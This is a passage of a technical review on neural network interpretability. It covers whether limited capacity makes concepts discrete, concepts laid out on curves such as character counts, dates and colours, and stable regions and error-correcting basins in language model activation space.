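Another of Martínez's examples uses nine yes-or-no features, such as having wings or feathers. Each feature matches a hidden "bird or not" variable 95% of the time. Describing all nine exactly takes about 3.6 bits. With a single bit, the encoder can record whether most of the features are present, and the decoder then returns all nine or none. This cuts the error per feature from 50% to 5%. Krishnamachari calculates a similar reduction for sequences of three binary symbols in which each symbol tends to repeat the one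 before. As the allowed error grows, the number of three-symbol words in the optimal code falls from eight to six to two.

In a 1998 experiment by Smith and Minda, people sorted six-digit strings into two classes. One class consisted mostly of strings like 000010 and the other mostly of strings like 111011, but each also contained one odd string that looked like a member of the other class. People misclassified the odd strings at first and later learned to place them correctly. Smith and Minda interpreted this as a switch from using prototypes to using remembered exemplars. Martínez added the class as a seventh digit and computed the optimal code at rates from 0.8 to 1.5 bits. Near 1 bit, the code conveys little more than "mostly 0s" or "mostly 1s", so it misplaces the odd strings. As the rate rises, the code can increasingly give them their own signals. If practice raises the rate, as Martínez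 assumes, the change in people's behaviour can be explained without a switch of strategy. The model matches only the overall pattern of people's results, because it has no parameters to fit to their actual scores.

Martínez adds that prototypes correspond to real kinds only if the world is already clumpy. If the clumps are Gaussian, the atoms also require a rate low enough that the code leaves out the scatter within each clump.

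### Does limited capacity make a network's concepts discrete?

When the argument from scarcity is applied to neural networks, each step goes beyond what the theorems establish. The argument is that a network has only a few bits for each concept, the best code with few bits uses separate points, and training finds the best code, so the network's concepts are discrete.

A network's total capacity is limited, but that doesn't fix the share each concept gets. The 8,192 bits that fit in one of Pythia-70M's activations are far more than any single concept is likely to need. Scarcity arises because many features share the space. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure this sharing by training an SAE on a layer and working out each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation strength. They then compute

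F = e^H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to hold its features without interference. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give F = 2.6. Superposition means that F exceeds the actual number of neurons. Bereska and colleagues found little or none in compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, so the pressure depends on the task. F also counts features and leaves open how many bits each one carries. By the Gaussian formula, interference that causes an error of 1% of a feature's variance would still leave 3.3 bits, enough for about ten levels.

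In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compress and rebuild pictures of 1 to 50 black squares, varying capacity from 50 to 5,000 nats. They then fitted a linear regression to estimate the number of squares from the compressed code. As capacity fell, the estimates got steadily worse along a power-law curve, and large numbers came out too low. This looks like a gradual loss of precision rather than a collapse into a few number categories, although accuracy scores alone can't rule out clusters in the code. Even the smallest capacity, 50 nats or about 72 bits, was far more than the 5.6 bits needed to encode a number from 1 to 50. The networks presumably lost precision because training rewarded them for rebuilding whole pictures, so they also had to use those bits to encode the squares' positions and sizes.

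The discreteness theorem covers a single number, but activations have hundreds of dimensions. If the numbers are independent and the total error is the sum of their errors, the optimal reproduction combines the optimal reproductions of each number. Three points for each of 512 uniform numbers make a grid of 3⁵¹², or about 10²⁴⁴, points, which is discrete but too large to serve as a list of concepts. If one number is uniform and another is Gaussian, and both get some bits, the optimal reproduction is a set of parallel lines, discrete in one direction and continuous in the other.

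A circle is a more relevant case, because language models seem to arrange dates in a loop. Suppose dates lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 in a plane, and the error is squared distance. Rotating any code for them gives an equally good code, and a mixture of all the rotations is at least as good as any one of them. A continuous ring of rebuilt values is therefore optimal, and applying Fix's condition in the plane shows that every finite set of points is slightly worse. As β rises past 1, the single point at the centre expands into a small ring instead of splitting in two. The smoothness argument fails because, in two dimensions, a function like C can equal 1 all around a ring without being flat everywhere. For a concept with this shape, limited capacity alone is no reason to expect separate codes.

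Using squared error is itself an assumption. Ordinary training scores a language model's predictions, so an error in an activation matters only through its effect on later layers and the output. Martínez shows how much the choice of error measure can change the categories. In golf, a ball's position may matter only for its distance from the hole. The best categories are then rings around the hole, and a ball to the north belongs with one equally far to the south. An overseer who grouped balls by how close they are to each other would split up these categories. Similarly, if researchers compress a model's activations using squared error and find separate codes, those codes may reflect the researchers' error measure instead of the model's.

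Training is also not guaranteed to reach the optimum. Rose ran a standard clustering algorithm 25 times on a mixture of six Gaussians. The best run had an error of 6.4 and 80% of the runs got stuck at 12.5, whereas gradually raising β gave an error of 5.7. Language models learn by a different method and on a far harder problem, and their usual training objective has no penalty per bit.

Even a network under pressure to save bits might gain little from having few points. For the uniform source at 1 bit, Mao and colleagues compared their three-level code with an earlier 512-level code that used a similar amount of memory. The three-level code had an error of 0.0190. The 512-level code had an error of 0.0191, or 0.0179 after its designers tuned the levels. The lowest possible error was 0.0173. The tuning makes the comparison imperfect, but a code with hundreds of levels can come very close to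 an optimum that has only three.

Finally, rate-distortion theory ignores the computation needed to encode and decode, whereas a network has to compute with its codes. Martínez adds computational complexity as another quantity to minimize, as some work on SAEs does with polysemanticity, and sees it as the main reason to prefer atoms, since four signals are simpler to handle than a continuous range. That is plausible for looking up a category, but for arithmetic the layout of the codes matters more. If the weekdays lie in order on a circle, adding two days is the same rotation from any starting day. If they lie in random places, the network needs to store a separate answer for each starting day. Both layouts carry log₂7, or about 2.8, bits when all seven days are equally common, because rearranging the codes leaves the mutual information unchanged. A limit on bits therefore can't explain why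 the models that Engels and colleagues studied keep the days in order.

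## Concepts laid out along curves and surfaces

In the activation space of language models, weekdays lie in calendar order, years along a curve, colours around a loop, and places across a surface. These shapes are representation manifolds, which Modell defines as the set of points that a continuous, one-to-one map assigns to a concept's values.

The definition concerns only the concept's values, so it leaves open whether activations from ordinary text fill the curve and whether the output changes smoothly along it.

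### Why the curves bend

The curves in language models bend through several dimensions, even though one coordinate is enough to specify a point's position along a curve. A network could therefore store a quantity on a straight line instead.

One reason is that later layers read activations largely through weighted sums. If a quantity z lies on a straight line, every weighted sum has the form wz + b, which either rises or falls steadily as z grows, so it can't single out the middle of the range. Suppose instead that the network stores z as the pair (z, z²), which traces a curve. The weighted sum z − z² is 0 when z is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when z = 0.5, so a simple threshold can detect values near the middle. Modell and colleagues point out more generally that each further power of z takes another dimension and lets weighted sums compute a richer set of functions.

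Modell later found a case of this in Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Weighted sums of the activations could roughly separate each decade from the others and track the release date. For the names of places in the United States, weighted sums could roughly separate many of the states. An overseer who finds a direction for "the 1980s" therefore can't conclude that the model stores decades as separate items, because a curve of dates would also produce such a direction.

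Bending also helps keep values distinct. Gurnee and colleagues consider a model that must represent 150 different counts. If the counts lay on a straight line, spaced far enough apart to survive noise, the largest would need a far longer vector than the smallest. Transformers handle such differences badly, partly because they rescale vectors to a similar length between layers. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep them all distinct but use up 150 dimensions on one quantity. The directions would also be equally far apart, so an error of one would be as large as an error of a hundred. A curve that winds through a few dimensions avoids the problems of both arrangements.

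As a side effect, the winding makes the similarity between vectors rise and fall with their distance along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues took a ring of vectors in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest, and kept only the five dimensions that best preserved the ring. Neighbours stayed similar, but vectors somewhat further apart now pointed partly in opposite directions, and those even further apart became slightly similar. These ripples in similarity are a form of the interference that occurs in superposition.

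### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

The most detailed study of a model using such a curve concerns line breaks. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a model has to work out the width from earlier lines, count the characters so far in the current line and judge whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

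One test prompt limits lines to 50 characters, and its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so it fits.

To find out how the model stores the count, the researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 2 separately for each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, and within those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. A single weighted sum of the activation also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Someone who ran only this simpler test would have missed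 the curve and might have concluded that the count lies on a straight line.

The researchers had earlier found the ten character-count features in a dictionary of 10 million features made with a relative of the SAE. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. At most counts, two of the ten were active. Together, the ten could closely reconstruct all 150 averages, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

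The model also stores the width of the previous line, on a second curve, at the token for the line break. An attention head, one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer, compares this width with the current count. The head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix and the vectors at earlier positions by another, and it draws most on the earlier positions where the two results point the same way. In the residual stream, the cosine of the angle between the direction for a given count and the direction for the same width was at most about 0.25. After the head applied its two matrices, the direction for each count lined up almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. The head therefore draws on the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

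The same rotation works for every line width. If the count and the width lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply one by the other, and the product would keep growing without indicating when the two were nearly equal.

One head is not enough to pin down how many characters are left, because the first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. Other heads rotate the curves by different amounts, and adding the heads' outputs together puts each number of remaining characters at its own point on a new curve. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

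To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers erased the main directions of the count from an early layer. The model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They then altered the count in the aluminium prompt with

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where a is the activation, μ₄₂ is the average activation for the true count of 42, and μ_c is the average for some other count c. They made this change in three early layers, with a matching change at the token before. Even when they restricted it to the six dimensions, it was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

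The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to look for ways to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same places, and a line break remained the top prediction for most of them.

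This is strong evidence that the model computes with positions on a curve. The count is discrete in the sense that its values are whole numbers, but its representation appears continuous. When the researchers trained probes to predict the exact count, the typical error was about 5 characters, which they take as a sign of noise in the representation itself. Activations for 42 and 43 characters must then overlap heavily, and ordinary text fills the curve with no gaps between one count and the next. The weekdays, by contrast, formed separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues had removed the effect of context.

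### Measuring distance along a curve

If position on a curve stands for a value, distance along it might stand for the difference between two values. Modell and colleagues tested this on years, dates and colours.

The researchers first tested whether GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century in order. They used an SAE to isolate the part of each activation that concerns the year, linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, and measured its distance from 1900 along these links. The resulting order almost matched the calendar, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman rank correlation of over 0.99. For colours and dates, they used an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into a single vector. The colours formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red.

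To get from order to distance, they use their hypothesis about the cosine similarity of nearby values:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)

Here φ(z) is again the direction for the value z, and g is a smooth function that falls as the distance d grows from zero. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. For a small step d, c is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the step in activation space has a length of about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem:

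length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

Suppose the 365 days of the year lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. The constant relating distance to days is then 2π/365, or about 0.017 per day. Any 90-day span, such as 1 January to 1 April, covers 1.55 along the circle. A straight line between those two dates is only 1.40 long because it cuts across the circle. Distances therefore have to be measured along the curve, even though the assumption concerns only nearby values.

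For dates, distance along the loop and distance in the calendar had a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker. For years, recent ones were spread further apart than earlier ones. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. Both scales keep the years in the same order, so the rank correlations could not have distinguished them.

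The fit of 0.99 for years is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed. For colours and dates, they had to discard all but the first few principal components, and the discarded ones often had clear structure. The similarity between two dates in the model probably depends on more than the number of days between them.

### Why word statistics produce circles

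The previous section left open why models keep the weekdays in order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such shapes from how often words appear near each other. Their main assumption is a symmetry:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of two words, and P(i, j) is how often they occur close together. For months, the strength of the link depends only on how far apart the two months are, so January and March are linked as strongly as June and August. Karkada and colleagues found that this describes real text well.

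They work out the consequences for word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from these pairwise frequencies. If we write the strength of the link between every two months in a table, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in any such table are sine and cosine waves. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the vector for a month is, apart from a common factor,

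(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

The first two numbers place the months on a circle, and the later ones add ripples. In real text the links weaken roughly exponentially with the gap, at a rate set by a number σ. With many evenly spaced words, the size of the nth wave is then

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 1, the first wave has size 0.43 and the second 0.22. A plot of the two largest components therefore shows a plain circle, and ripples appear only when the plot includes more components. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with similar ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

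The embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order after the researchers deleted all data on two months appearing together from the Wikipedia statistics for 25,000 words. (They left out May, which is also an ordinary verb.) Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December and "beach" with August, so the rest of the vocabulary carries enough information to restore the circle. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of seasonal words, the circle didn't come back.

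This explains the order better than a shortage of bits does. It also weakens the inference from a circle to a continuous concept. The formula gives a position for each of the twelve months, and the circle appears even if no word or text ever produces a point between two of them. The time of year that makes "ski" and "beach" seasonal is continuous, but the model's vectors for the months could still be twelve separate points. The circle also doesn't show that the model computes with it. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Feucht and colleagues that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for arithmetic.

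The proofs cover fixed word vectors, but a transformer adjusts its vectors to the context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the month vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain this.

### Trees of concepts

Many concepts have no scale. A bird is an animal and an animal is an organism, but nothing lies halfway between a bird and a fish. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same kind of analysis to such concepts, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific.

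They measure distance by the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy, and find that words occur together less as this distance grows. In a small example, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The curve they fitted gives a link of 0.57 between "animal" and "bird" (one step apart), 0.17 between "bird" and "fish" (two steps), and 0.01 between "bird" and "flower" (four steps).

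The type of calculation that produced waves for the months of the year produces a series of splits for a branching hierarchy of words. Apart from a component that depends only on how general a word is, the largest component gives plants one sign and animals the other. The next components separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Each word's position amounts to a list of answers to yes-or-no questions, from the broadest to the most specific.

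Nava and Wyart looked for the same pattern in many WordNet trees with three levels of branching. They found it in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and it fitted much better than when they shuffled the words. Park and colleagues had earlier proposed that models represent a specific concept as the general concept plus a perpendicular refinement, so moving from "bird" to "fish" leaves "animal" unchanged. Nava and Wyart show that word statistics alone produce something close to this, without any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

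The same statistical process can produce either a circle or a set of branches, depending on how the concept's values relate to one another. This supports the view that no single shape suits all of a model's concepts. It also means that the shape reflects distances between words in text, so the shape does not by itself show that a model represents the values in between.

### From a curve to a continuous concept

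Bhalla and colleagues give more direct evidence that some concepts affect the output continuously. They put different ages, temperatures, days and colours into fixed sentences and recorded the activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for colours, for example, formed a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly. The same happened when the model had to name a colour from its numerical code or describe a temperature in words.

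A smooth change in probabilities can come from two separate values. For example, a model can become steadily less likely to answer "Wednesday" and more likely to answer "Thursday", even though no day lies between them. The evidence for a continuous representation would be stronger if moving halfway from the representation of 10 degrees to that of 30 made 20 the most likely answer, instead of making 10 and 30 equally likely.

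Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small network that predicts the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The network's vectors for different images formed a string, ordered by the car's position. Moving a vector along the string made the car in the predicted image move smoothly over the hill, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the string garbled the image or made the car jump. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied language model activations as the mean of a distribution varied between 300 and 700. Following the curve of activations kept the model's predictions much closer to a distribution of the intended form than moving in a straight line did. The quantities in both studies, the car's position and the distribution's mean, were already continuous.

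Curves drawn through average activations need particular care, because an average can fall where there are no activations. Gupta and colleagues used sentences about two possible days. Some activations were near one day and some near the other, so the overall average looked like an intermediate value until the researchers analysed the two groups separately.

A curve through the averages also leaves out how far context moves each concept. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, treat each concept as a cloud of points, one for each context. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into five others meant to elicit such things as the word's category or sensory properties. Each word moved in its own direction. In all the models they tested, the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variation, and abstract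 words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. To find out whether activations fill the curve, researchers have to check whether neighbouring clouds overlap, as the probe errors suggest they do for character counts.

Points between the averages are also a problem, because ordinary text may never produce them. Bhalla and colleagues' path from Wednesday to Thursday passes through such points, and Gupta and colleagues found no text that reliably produced them. A smooth output along that path shows how the network responds to artificial activations, but not that it uses such activations to process ordinary text. The line-breaking study mostly avoids this problem because the researchers inserted averages that correspond to counts found in real text.

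The choice of concepts also limits how far these results generalise. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately started with concepts that can vary continuously, and Gurnee and colleagues had to know the quantity before they could fit its curve. Even a long list of curves for dates, colours and counts is therefore little evidence of what share of a model's concepts are curved, or of whether deception is one of them.

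Searches that don't begin with a chosen concept partly answer this objection. Bhalla and colleagues grouped SAE features by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other. They found groups they expected, for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one that forms a scale of how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Goodfire reports a similar discovery, a curve of words that runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". These results show that curves exist beyond the textbook examples. But both searches looked for groups of features that form a shape, so they don't show how many concepts lack one. Bhalla and colleagues are also cautious about the word "manifold", which they describe as partly a convention and partly a hope.

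## Regions of activation space with sharp boundaries

When researchers move an activation along the curve for one concept, the model's output can change gradually. When they move it towards the activation from an unrelated text, the output often barely changes at first, then changes abruptly, then barely changes again. This pattern suggests that activation space contains stable regions within which the output stays nearly the same. "Discrete" here describes how the output responds as the activation moves.

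### Stable regions, clusters and polytopes

*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student's thesis proposal, defines the stable region of an activation as the connected part of activation space around it where the output stays within a distance r of the original output. The tolerance r sets how far the output can move and still count as having "barely changed". A larger r gives a larger region that contains the smaller one.

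By this definition every activation has a stable region, even in an untrained network, so the interesting question is whether the region has a sharp edge. Suppose the output has made 5% of its total change when the activation is 45% of the way to its destination, and 95% when it is 55% of the way. Any tolerance between 5% and 95% of the total change then puts the edge between 45% and 55% of the way. If the output changed steadily instead, the researcher's choice of tolerance would determine where the edge fell.

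Clusters show where activations from ordinary text fall, and they may not match the regions where the model's output is stable. The output could change steadily across the empty space between two clusters, and activations could fill a stable region evenly right up to its edge.

Polytopes are another kind of region, and far smaller. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes them for a network of MLP layers that use ReLU. Each neuron in the first layer divides the space with a flat boundary, outputting zero on one side and a weighted sum on the other. Together, these boundaries cut the space into flat-sided pieces, the polytopes, which later layers cut up further. No neuron switches on or off inside a polytope, so the network is exactly linear there (a weighted sum plus a constant). The number of polytopes grows exponentially with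 the number of neurons.

Exactly linear does not mean flat. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = 10 ReLU(x − 0.45) − 10 ReLU(x − 0.55)

The output is 0 until x reaches 0.45, rises to 1 at 0.55, and stays at 1. The outer two of the three polytopes are stable regions, and the steep middle one is the boundary between them. In a larger network, thousands of neurons could switch on or off within the flat parts, each with a negligible effect on the output, so one stable region could contain an enormous number of polytopes.

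### From one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such regions in language models. They took two prompts and recorded the activations A and B at the last token of each, after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again with a blend in place of A:

A + α(B − A)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from A to B. If F gives the residual stream after the last layer, the change in output is

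d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

The researchers measured this at 50 values of α and divided by d(1), so that every curve ended at 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very". The most likely next words were "quiet" and "a", respectively. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the curve for this pair was flat, jumped sharply once, then was flat again. The curves for two other dissimilar pairs had the same shape. For three similar pairs, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one. The conclusion about similar prompts is less secure, because dividing by d(1) hides the size of the total change, so a straight curve could come from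 a small change or a large one.

The researchers then tested five OLMo and Qwen2 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models. The curves were almost straight in untrained models and steepened during training, so the models learn the sharp boundaries. The researchers also coloured flat slices of activation space by which of three outputs each point produced. During training, a smooth blend of colours turned into solid patches, and a few slices appeared to show one region splitting into two.

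Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and do not explain why. This exception may not apply to every Gemma model or every method. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B when they rotated early activations towards chosen directions.

To compare stable regions with polytopes, Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had changed sign by the end of each path. A gate is a number that controls how much one MLP unit passes on. Typically hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates had changed sign, although the output seemed to jump only once. The total number of sign changes must be higher, because the count leaves out the other layers and any gate that changed sign and then changed back.

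Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the jump through GPT-2 Large. The flat stretches became flatter and the jump steeper with each layer the altered activation passed through. Holding the attention layers' outputs fixed along the path hardly changed the curve, but holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the flat stretches. More MLP neurons switched on or off per step near the jump than elsewhere, so polytope boundaries are more densely packed at the edge of a stable region.

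A sharp boundary can form without a drastic change at any single layer. Suppose each layer takes a point at position s on the line between two activations and moves it to 3s² − 2s³. One layer moves a point from 0.40 only to 0.35, but five layers move it to 0.03. By symmetry, five layers move a point at 0.60 to 0.97.

### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used circles instead of straight lines, so that the activation keeps the same length along the whole path:

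γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to x. The circle starts at x, points along u at 90 degrees and reaches −x at 180 degrees. The researchers passed every point through a block of layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle θ increased. The layers keep neighbouring points close together where this speed is low and spread them apart where it is high.

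Finlayson and colleagues call a low-speed stretch an attracting basin. Points in a basin draw together only relative to points outside it, and they need not all end up in the same place. These basins also describe the effect of a few layers, whereas a stable region depends on the final output.

For comparison, they made two kinds of artificial activations that shared simple statistics with natural ones. They sampled one kind from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, and made the other by shuffling each coordinate among the natural activations. They drew circles through pairs of activations. The speed usually peaked between two natural activations from randomly chosen texts, and the researchers call this peak a velocity barrier. Two artificial activations usually shared one basin, with no barrier between them.

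Barrier height alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996 in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair, so guessing would give 0.5.

The layers also seemed to correct artificial activations. Natural activations grew moderately in length from layer to layer, while artificial ones shrank at many layers. After several layers, the artificial ones began to grow at close to the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as movement towards the regions that activations from natural text occupy.

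Earlier work on GPT-2 found similar evidence. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), rotating a natural activation in a random direction had little effect on the output until about 40 degrees, whereas activations drawn from a Gaussian showed no such plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that this may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter comparison, with artificial activations built from SAE directions. Even when these matched how often the directions are normally active and the angles between them, their plateaus were weaker than those around natural activations. Natural activations therefore seem to have some structure that an arbitrary combination of SAE directions lacks.

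### Steering from one basin to another

If natural activations sit in separate basins, steering may work by moving an activation over the barrier between them. Finlayson and colleagues tested this first on refusal, in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Then they mapped the space around each token of the model's answers to "Why is the sky blue?" and "How do I poison someone?". Many of the maps showed two basins along the refusal direction, with activations from the helpful answer in one and those from the refusal in the other.

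Researchers usually steer refusal by adding a small vector at every token. Finlayson and colleagues instead moved only the activation at the first token of the answer about the sky into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later tokens tended to fall in the basin without further steering. This shows that changing the activation at one position can be enough to cause a refusal. It is weaker evidence that the basin keeps later activations inside it, because a model that has written the opening words of a refusal is likely to continue it anyway.

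The language experiment gives better numbers. The researchers averaged the activations for English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and used the differences as steering directions. Maps along these directions showed three basins, one per language, with English the largest. A steering vector of fixed strength might stop short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it, so they also tried an adaptive method. For each activation, it looks for the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin and steers to that point. They tested it on 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and 10,000 tokens of other English web text:

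| Steering strength | Chinese next token, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Non-Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. The adaptive method gave a higher share of Chinese tokens than the tuned strength on both sets, by about one percentage point on Wikipedia and three on the other text. (The 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens that Finlayson and colleagues report is relative, from 8.2% to 6.6%.) The basins therefore help predict how strongly to steer. But on Wikipedia, the best strength for each token gave 10 percentage points more Chinese than the adaptive method,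 so the bottom of the basin is often not the best target.

Basins also complicate steering as a test of whether a model uses a feature. A change too small to leave the starting basin may have almost no effect on the output even if the model uses the feature.

### The error-correction hypothesis

Superposition offers a reason for models to learn stable regions. Because of interference, an absent feature can read slightly above zero, and the error can grow if later layers compute with it. Suppose an absent feature reads 0.07 and each layer doubles the error. After three layers the reading is 0.56, closer to "present" than to "absent". Two ReLU neurons can prevent this:

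r(y) = 2 ReLU(y − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(y − 0.75)

Any reading below 0.25 becomes 0 and any reading above 0.75 becomes 1. This removes the error of 0.07 before it can grow, and returns a present feature that reads 1.08 to 1. A network with many such corrections would have stable regions, because small changes would not affect its output until one of them crossed a threshold.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that a single MLP layer with d dimensions can correct errors in roughly d^1.5 on-or-off features at once, provided that few are present at a time. A deep network can keep errors from building up by alternating these correction layers with layers that compute. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues call the flat regions in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" of error correction.

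Flat regions have a simpler explanation than superposition, which is one reason to interpret them cautiously. Small differences in wording usually shouldn't change what comes next, so the output of any model that predicts well has to stay nearly the same across many small differences in activations.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore tested a more specific prediction. If correction works feature by feature, a change along one feature should affect the output more than an equal change divided between two, because each half is easier to suppress. They modelled the effect of a change as depending on

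w₁|a|ᵖ + w₂|b|ᵖ

where a and b are the sizes of the change along two directions, and w₁ and w₂ allow for the model's sensitivity to each. If p is 2, dividing the change makes no difference. If p is above 2, a divided change has to be larger to have the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.3 for pairs of directions that stood for concepts such as gender, wealth or a particular language, and about 2.0 for random directions. Five other models gave similar results.

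The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3 and equal weights, a change divided evenly between two directions has to be only about 5% larger than a change along one direction to have the same effect. The directions probably matched the model's own features imperfectly, which would lower p. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from those features. Their early attempts to find features by searching for high p failed because some directions with a high p did not otherwise behave like features.

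*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between the two additions was about −0.2, so if they are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The paper suggests that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. This seems to be a separate mechanism from the one behind stable regions. GPT-2 and Phi models have stable regions but don't show this pattern, so stable regions can't depend on it.

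### What a jump shows about a concept

The jumps may reflect a choice between next tokens more than a boundary between concepts. A model should predict an adjective after "very" and usually a noun phrase after "in", so any path between their activations has to switch from one kind of prediction to the other. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, the difference in logits between the two most likely next tokens followed much the same curve as d(α). Among their pairs from books, the pairs with the gentlest curves all ended in the same token, while the pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. One pair with a gentle curve ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little except their last word. After only one layer, an activation still mostly reflects the current token, so "similar" here may mean little more than "ending in the same word".

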